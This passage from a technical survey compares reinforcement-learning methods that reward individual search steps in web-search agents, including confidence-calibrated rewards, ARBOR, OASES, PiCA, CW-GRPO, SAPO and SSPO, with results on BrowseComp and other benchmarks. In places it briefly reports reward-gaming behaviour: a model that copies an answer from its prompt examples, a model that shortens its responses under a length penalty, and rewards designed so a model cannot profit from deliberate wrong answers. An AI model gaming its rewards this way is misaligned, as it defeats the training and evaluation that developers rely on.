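The model was already far too confident without search, and both search and training made it more so. Reinforcement learning does not always increase overconfidence. When Xuan and colleagues trained the model to solve mathematics problems by running code, its confidence in wrong answers on AIME 2024 fell from 0.968 without tools to 0.868. They suggest that a program gives clear feedback when something is wrong, while search results are noisy. A search engine also nearly always returns something that looks relevant, which may make a wrong answer seem well supported.

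Their remedy is to include the model's stated confidence, q, in the reward. The reward is 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the model maximises its expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right. The reward is at most zero for a wrong answer and at least 1 for a right one, so the model cannot gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with low confidence.

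This kind of training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by up to 68%, while accuracy remained competitive. It also made the model up to 17% better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so the model did more than lower all its confidence scores by the same amount. With reliable scores, users could decide how confident the model must be before they accept an answer without checking the sources.

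## Long searches on the open web, where success is rare

Most experiments with answer rewards and retrieval rewards use questions that need only a few searches. Finding an answer on the open web can take dozens of searches and page visits, and most attempts fail. BrowseComp, a set of very hard questions from OpenAI, is a common test of this kind of search.

In *Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization for Deep Search Agents*, Haoze Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for such tasks. One of their questions describes a person only as someone who works for a consultancy with offices across Europe and Asia, specialises in medical technology software, holds a foundation-level certificate in software architecture and sits on a conference committee. One search is unlikely to find this person, so the model has to identify the company and the conference, collect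 names and check them. On BrowseComp, the model took about 38 turns per question. It answered 11.7% of questions correctly after learning to imitate good searches but before any reinforcement learning.

### Why one score teaches so little

If a model succeeds 2% of the time, eight attempts at a question all fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, and under GRPO such a group provides no learning signal. Over 90% of the remaining groups contain exactly one success, which gets an advantage of +2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. The update therefore depends heavily on that one attempt, which may have been a lucky guess. Making more attempts per question would help, but it takes 35 to have an even chance of at least one success, and each may involve dozens of searches.

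Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on ordinary multi-hop questions. The models made eight attempts per question, with up to ten Google searches each. In 41–48% of these groups of eight attempts, every attempt earned the same answer reward. All eight were right in 24–30% of groups, all were wrong in 14–15%, and all had the same partial F1 in about 3%. On questions as hard as BrowseComp's, groups with only wrong answers should make up a far larger share.

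Researchers can avoid some of these groups by training on easier questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model used by Haoze Wu and colleagues correctly answered 46% of a sample of 50 training questions, about four times its success rate on BrowseComp. They also replaced uninformative groups in each batch with copies of informative ones. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves the uninformative groups out. In the *ARBOR* experiments, DAPO scored half a point higher than GRPO at 4B parameters, about the same at 8B and 1.7 points lower at 14B. With all of these methods, the model still learns nothing from the failed attempts in uninformative groups.

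Even an informative group gives little guidance about which turns in a long search helped. In a 38-turn search, the turn that found the decisive page gets the same advantage as the other 37. This weakness already contributes to collapse in shorter searches, so several research teams have tried to score individual steps.

### Comparing failed attempts by general criteria

In ARBOR, an outside language model, Qwen-Plus, looks at groups of attempts with both better and worse answers and drafts criteria for how the better attempts searched differently. ARBOR keeps a draft only if it gives the attempts different scores and those scores do not conflict with the answer scores. After eight drafts accumulate, Qwen-Plus merges them into criteria that apply to any question. The most used criterion favours attempts that find the standard name of a person or thing before searching for facts about it.

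The program keeps at most six general criteria and applies two at a time. The judge compares pairs of attempts, and an attempt scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. These scores can differ even when every answer is wrong.

Suppose four attempts all fail but follow the correct format, with average scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. ARBOR subtracts the group's mean, reduces negative scores to a quarter and multiplies everything by 0.1, giving rewards of 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.0125. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which produces advantages of +1.69, −0.39, −0.39 and −0.91. A bonus of 0.05 can therefore affect the model's update about as much as a correct answer does in a mixed group. This lets the model learn from failed groups, but what it learns from them depends entirely on the judge's scores.

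ARBOR's rewards differed between attempts in 54–61% of the groups where every answer was wrong. Average accuracy, as judged by Qwen-Plus, rose from 55.6% to 59.6% for the 4B model, from 56.9% to 61.1% for the 8B and from 60.8% to 62.8% for the 14B. Because Qwen-Plus also supplied the training signal, Liu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a DeepSeek model as judge and found almost the same gains. Exact match rose by only 1.5 to 2.0 points.

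It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning on questions where every attempt failed. The researchers also tested a version that discarded its criteria after each question. This version needs a better and a worse answer to write a criterion, so it should have no signal when every attempt fails. At 4B, it gained three of the four points. At 8B it gained 1.6 of the 4.2, and at 14B it scored slightly below GRPO. Keeping the criteria seems to matter more for the larger models, but the four test sets have only 725 questions in total.

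### Rewarding a better chance of success

Another approach estimates after each search how close the model is to a correct answer, and rewards the change. If φ(t) is the estimate after search t, the rewards for all the searches add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\phi(t)-\phi(t-1)\big)=\phi(T)-\phi(0)$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is a telescoping sum. A search that makes the estimate worse and another that repairs the damage cancel out, so the model cannot collect rewards by going back and forth. The total depends only on where the search begins and ends.

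*OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) obtains the estimate by having the model answer the question after each search and scoring that answer with F1. The reward for each search is half the change in F1, and the reward for the final answer is its full F1.

One question asks for the birthday of the director of *The Opposite of Sex*, which is April 14, 1955. Before searching, the model guesses "April 20, 1962", which has an F1 of 0.33. The first search identifies the director as Don Roos, and the model changes its guess to "April 14, 1950", which raises F1 to 0.67. The second search finds the right date, which raises F1 to 1. The reward for each search is half the F1 gain, or about 0.17, for a total of 0.33. Both searches deserve credit, but the size of the first reward depended on how many parts of a guessed date happened to match.

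This estimate works only if the model can answer from incomplete evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained only to search could get the final answer right even when all its intermediate answers were wrong. In one case it answered a question about a room in the White House with a population figure copied from an example in its prompt. OASES therefore trains the model on the intermediate answers too. These answers are short and make up about 15% of the text generated in training.

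Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, trained a separate 3B model to estimate the chance of success, f. The reward for a search is

$$r_t=\log f(t)-\log f(t-1)$$

If the estimated chance goes from 0.1 to 0.2, back to 0.1 and then to 0.8, the three searches receive rewards of +0.69, −0.69 and +2.08. The first two cancel, so the total is log(0.8/0.1), or 2.08.

To train the estimator, Liu, Niu and colleagues collected about 60,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V3. A language-model judge marked the steps that found a needed intermediate answer using the corresponding query. PiCA also subtracts a growing penalty from the third search on, so its actual rewards do not telescope exactly. When they used this penalty without the estimator, the model learned to shorten its responses, and performance collapsed after about 100 training steps.

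Neither method scales easily to BrowseComp. OASES's model made fewer than two searches per question on average, and PiCA allowed at most four. In a long search, the model may rule out many candidates without being able to name the right one. Its intermediate answers would then all have an F1 of zero, and OASES would give the useful searches no credit. PiCA could credit them, but it gives the same credit when the estimated probability of success rises from 0.1% to 0.2% as when it rises from 40% to 80%. Its estimator would therefore have to be accurate for very small probabilities, where mistakes are hard to detect.

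*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses telescoping rewards without a reference answer. It groups the final answers from several attempts by meaning and rewards steps that make the attempt's own group of answers more probable. Groups with more attempts and better support in the retrieved text count for more. This could be useful where nobody knows the answer, but it seems risky when success is rare. If 2% of attempts are right, the most common answer to a question may well be wrong, and the method would then depend on the check for support in the retrieved text to avoid reinforcing it.

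### Dividing up the outcome reward

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* proposes CW-GRPO, which keeps the outcome reward but divides it differently among the searches. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges whether each search in a successful attempt contributed, meaning that it found new relevant evidence and the search agent's reasoning was correct. The advantage then goes only to the contributing searches, instead of being split equally among all the searches.

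Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of +1 and two of its four searches contributed. Those two searches get +2 each, the other two get 0, and the final answer keeps its +1. In a failed attempt, every search keeps the same negative advantage, because the researchers found it too hard to tell which search was to blame. An attempt may fail just because the document collection lacks the answer.

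With Qwen3-8B, CW-GRPO scored 31.38% by exact match, compared with 29.88% for GRPO and 30.19% for PPO. The paper reports a relative gain of 5.0% over GRPO, but the difference is about six questions out of 400. The judge found that only about 14% of the searches in successful attempts contributed nothing, so there was little credit to reassign. When the judge used just one of its two tests, CW-GRPO scored 29.19% with one and 28.56% with the other, both below ordinary GRPO.

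*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge with a graph for each training question. The graph links the people, places and things involved, including the answer. An item d links away from the answer is worth 2⁻ᵈ. A step receives this value as a reward when an item first appears in the search results, and again when the model first mentions it in its reasoning.

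One of their examples asks for the birth city of the director of *Inception*. The answer, London, is worth 1, while Christopher Nolan is worth 0.5 and the film 0.25. Suppose the first search returns a passage about the film and Nolan, which earns 0.75. The second search looks up the film's genre and earns nothing. In the third step, the model mentions Nolan and finds London, which earns 1.5.

Their training method, SAPO, standardises these values within the attempt and limits them to between −1 and 1. The three steps then have step scores s of 0, −1 and +1. The advantage of each step is

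$$A_t = A + 0.5\,|A|\,s_t$$

where A is the ordinary GRPO advantage. If A is +1, the three steps get +1, +0.5 and +1.5. If the attempt fails and A is −1, they get −1, −1.5 and −0.5. The step that found London still receives a penalty, but only a third of the penalty for the wasted search. If A is zero, the step scores have no effect.

The reward for mentioning items is meant to make the model use what it finds. Models trained with it did mention more of the retrieved items, but a model can also mention more items by copying names from the results into its reasoning. The graph does not show whether a mention reflects copying or real use.

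### Judging a failed search with hindsight

A model that already has the key evidence can often identify which steps of a failed search were sensible. Haoze Wu and colleagues use this in SSPO. DeepSeek-V3.2 first collected short pieces of evidence for about 6,000 training questions, an average of five per question. After a failed attempt, a copy of the model calculates the probability of each step with the evidence and the wrong answer added to its input.

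They could have trained the model to imitate the copy directly, but the copy has little reason to search because it already has the evidence. On a sample of training questions, providing the evidence raised accuracy from 46% to 82% and cut the number of turns from 17.7 to 3.5. A model that imitated this behaviour would stop searching too early on real questions, where it wouldn't have the evidence. In a test on part of BrowseComp, direct imitation reduced the number of turns from 36.1 to 30.9 and scored 11.8%, compared with 12.8% for GRPO.

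SSPO therefore uses the copy only to adjust the penalties. For a failed attempt with a negative advantage, the trainer multiplies the advantage of each step by

$$w=\min\left(\frac{P_{\text{model}}}{P_{\text{hindsight}}},\;1+\epsilon\right)$$

where the two P's are the probabilities of the whole step without and with the evidence. Suppose the advantage is −0.5 and the upper limit on w is 1.2. If the evidence makes a step twice as probable, its advantage shrinks to −0.25. If the evidence makes a step half as probable, the ratio is 2, the limit reduces it to 1.2, and the advantage becomes −0.6.

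Small differences in token probability add up over a step. If the evidence makes each of 200 tokens 1% more probable, the whole step becomes about seven times as probable and loses most of its penalty, so many weights are probably near zero or at the limit. Scoring whole steps still worked better than scoring each token separately, with 14.5% against 11.8% on the same part of BrowseComp.

In the question about the consultancy employee, the copy reduced the penalty for a single query that checked one candidate's connection to medical technology. It increased the penalty for a step that sent four broad queries at once, although those queries shared more words with the evidence. Across the data, steps that the evidence made more probable contained fewer queries.

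On the full BrowseComp test, GRPO raised the score from 11.7% to 13.6% and SSPO raised it to 15.7%. SSPO also scored higher than GRPO on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants (49.3% against 47.3%), and on FRAMES, a set of questions about facts and reasoning (73.0% against 69.8%). After 100 training steps, it outperformed a GRPO model trained for 200. SSPO adds about 5% overhead to each training step, not counting the one-time collection of evidence.

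### What the step signals need

All these methods need more than questions with checkable answers. The gains in the table are in percentage points over outcome-only training in the same study.

| Method | Extra requirement | Can learn when every attempt fails | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOR | outside judge that compares attempts | yes | 2.0 to 4.2, judged accuracy |
| OASES | extra answers after each search | sometimes | 1.7 to 2.2, F1 |
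| PiCA | estimator trained on 60,000 labelled attempts | yes | 5.2 (3B) and 4.6 (7B), exact match |
| CW-GRPO | outside judge of each search | no | 1.3 to 1.5, exact match |
| SAPO | graph for each training question | only if formats differ | 0.6 (8B) and 27.9 (30B), BrowseComp |
| SSPO | evidence for each training question | only if formats differ | 2.1 (8B), BrowseComp |

Of these methods, only SAPO and SSPO were tested on BrowseComp. Both multiply the outcome advantage, which is zero when every attempt in a group fails, so they provide no training signal for those groups. ARBOR, PiCA and sometimes OASES can provide one, but their experiments used much shorter searches. So far, there is no direct evidence that a step signal can make training work on questions the model almost never answers correctly.

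A frozen outside judge can also make results worse. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced the co-trained judge in OASES with a frozen one, F1 on HotpotQA fell to between 57.1 and 57.7, depending on the judge, below the 58.4 reached by outcome-only training. Even GPT-4o as the judge helped only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, not on HotpotQA or MuSiQue.

### Whether the baselines were strong enough

OASES leads published systems by much more than it leads its own outcome-only version. On HotpotQA, its F1 is 60.6, compared with 51.2 for Search-R1 and 58.4 for outcome-only training in the OASES setup. The step rewards and the training on intermediate answers therefore account for 2.2 points of the 9.4-point lead over Search-R1. The rest, more than three quarters of the lead, comes from other differences in training.

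PiCA reaches an exact match of 0.396 with the 3B instruct model and 0.426 with the 7B. Both scores are well above its own outcome-only baseline, but about five points below what Deng and colleagues got from the same starting models by stabilizing GRPO. For questions that need only a few searches, stable training again seems to matter more than rewarding individual steps.

SAPO's results are the hardest to interpret. The 30B model scored 13.9% on BrowseComp with imitation, 14.9% with GRPO and 42.8% with SAPO. GRPO had improved the same model by 14 points on another search benchmark, xbench-DS, so its one-point gain on BrowseComp is odd. The GRPO baseline may have been poorly tuned for such long searches, or its run may have gone wrong.

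With the 8B model, SAPO scored 4.9% on BrowseComp and GRPO 4.3%. Liu, Feng and colleagues also tried other settings for the weight of the step scores and for how quickly an item's value falls with distance, as well as versions that rewarded only retrieving or only mentioning items. None of these beat GRPO on BrowseComp, so SAPO's advantage at 8B depends on one particular combination of settings. On GAIA, that advantage is one question out of 103. If the graph reward caused the 28-point gain at 30B, one would expect a clearer effect at 8B, although the stronger model may have had more good searches to reinforce.

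SSPO's comparison with GRPO is more convincing because both methods used the same starting model, questions and tools, and GRPO had twice as many training steps. Still, the evidence comes from one model size, and the gain on BrowseComp is about two points.

### BrowseComp scores and the laboratories' agents

Several commercial and open-weight models from 2025 scored far higher on BrowseComp than these 8B models. Liu, Feng and colleagues list published scores of 49.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 52.0% for Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and they got 40.7% when they ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch themselves. But Kimi K2, a much larger model from Moonshot AI, had a published score of only 14.1%, slightly below the 8B model trained with SSPO. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are much newer, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what is now possible.

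BrowseComp scores also depend heavily on the tools a model has. WebExplorer-8B, an open search agent, scored 15.7% in its original paper but only 2.9% when Liu, Feng and colleagues ran it. WebSailor-7B fell from 6.7% to 1.0%. Their setup had a search engine that returned titles, short summaries and URLs, but no tool for opening a page. An agent that had learned to read whole pages would be at a serious disadvantage. This dependence on tools makes it unsafe to compare SAPO's 4.9% with SSPO's 15.7%, even though both started from Qwen3-8B.

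Some evidence suggests that outcome rewards can be part of training a strong agent. Liu, Feng and colleagues cite Tongyi DeepResearch as a success for rewards that score the whole trajectory. Moonshot presents its agent Kimi-Researcher as the product of end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which one process trains the whole agent. Hu, Dai and colleagues say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 by combining large amounts of synthetic tool-use data with reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments.

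However, a high score does not show how much the reward improved a laboratory's agent, which also benefits from its base model, its training questions and any demonstrations it has imitated. The smaller experiments separate some of these influences. In both SAPO and SSPO, training began with imitation, and outcome-only GRPO then added only 1.0 to 1.9 points on BrowseComp. It added 2.5 to 12.7 points on GAIA, where the models already succeeded much more often.

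The same reward could be more useful in larger training runs. A stronger starting model succeeds more often, and a larger budget allows more attempts per question, so fewer groups consist entirely of failures. At a success rate of 20%, eight attempts all fail only 17% of the time. Outcome rewards may therefore work well for long searches once a model can already complete a fair share of them, but how it should learn to reach that point remains an open question.
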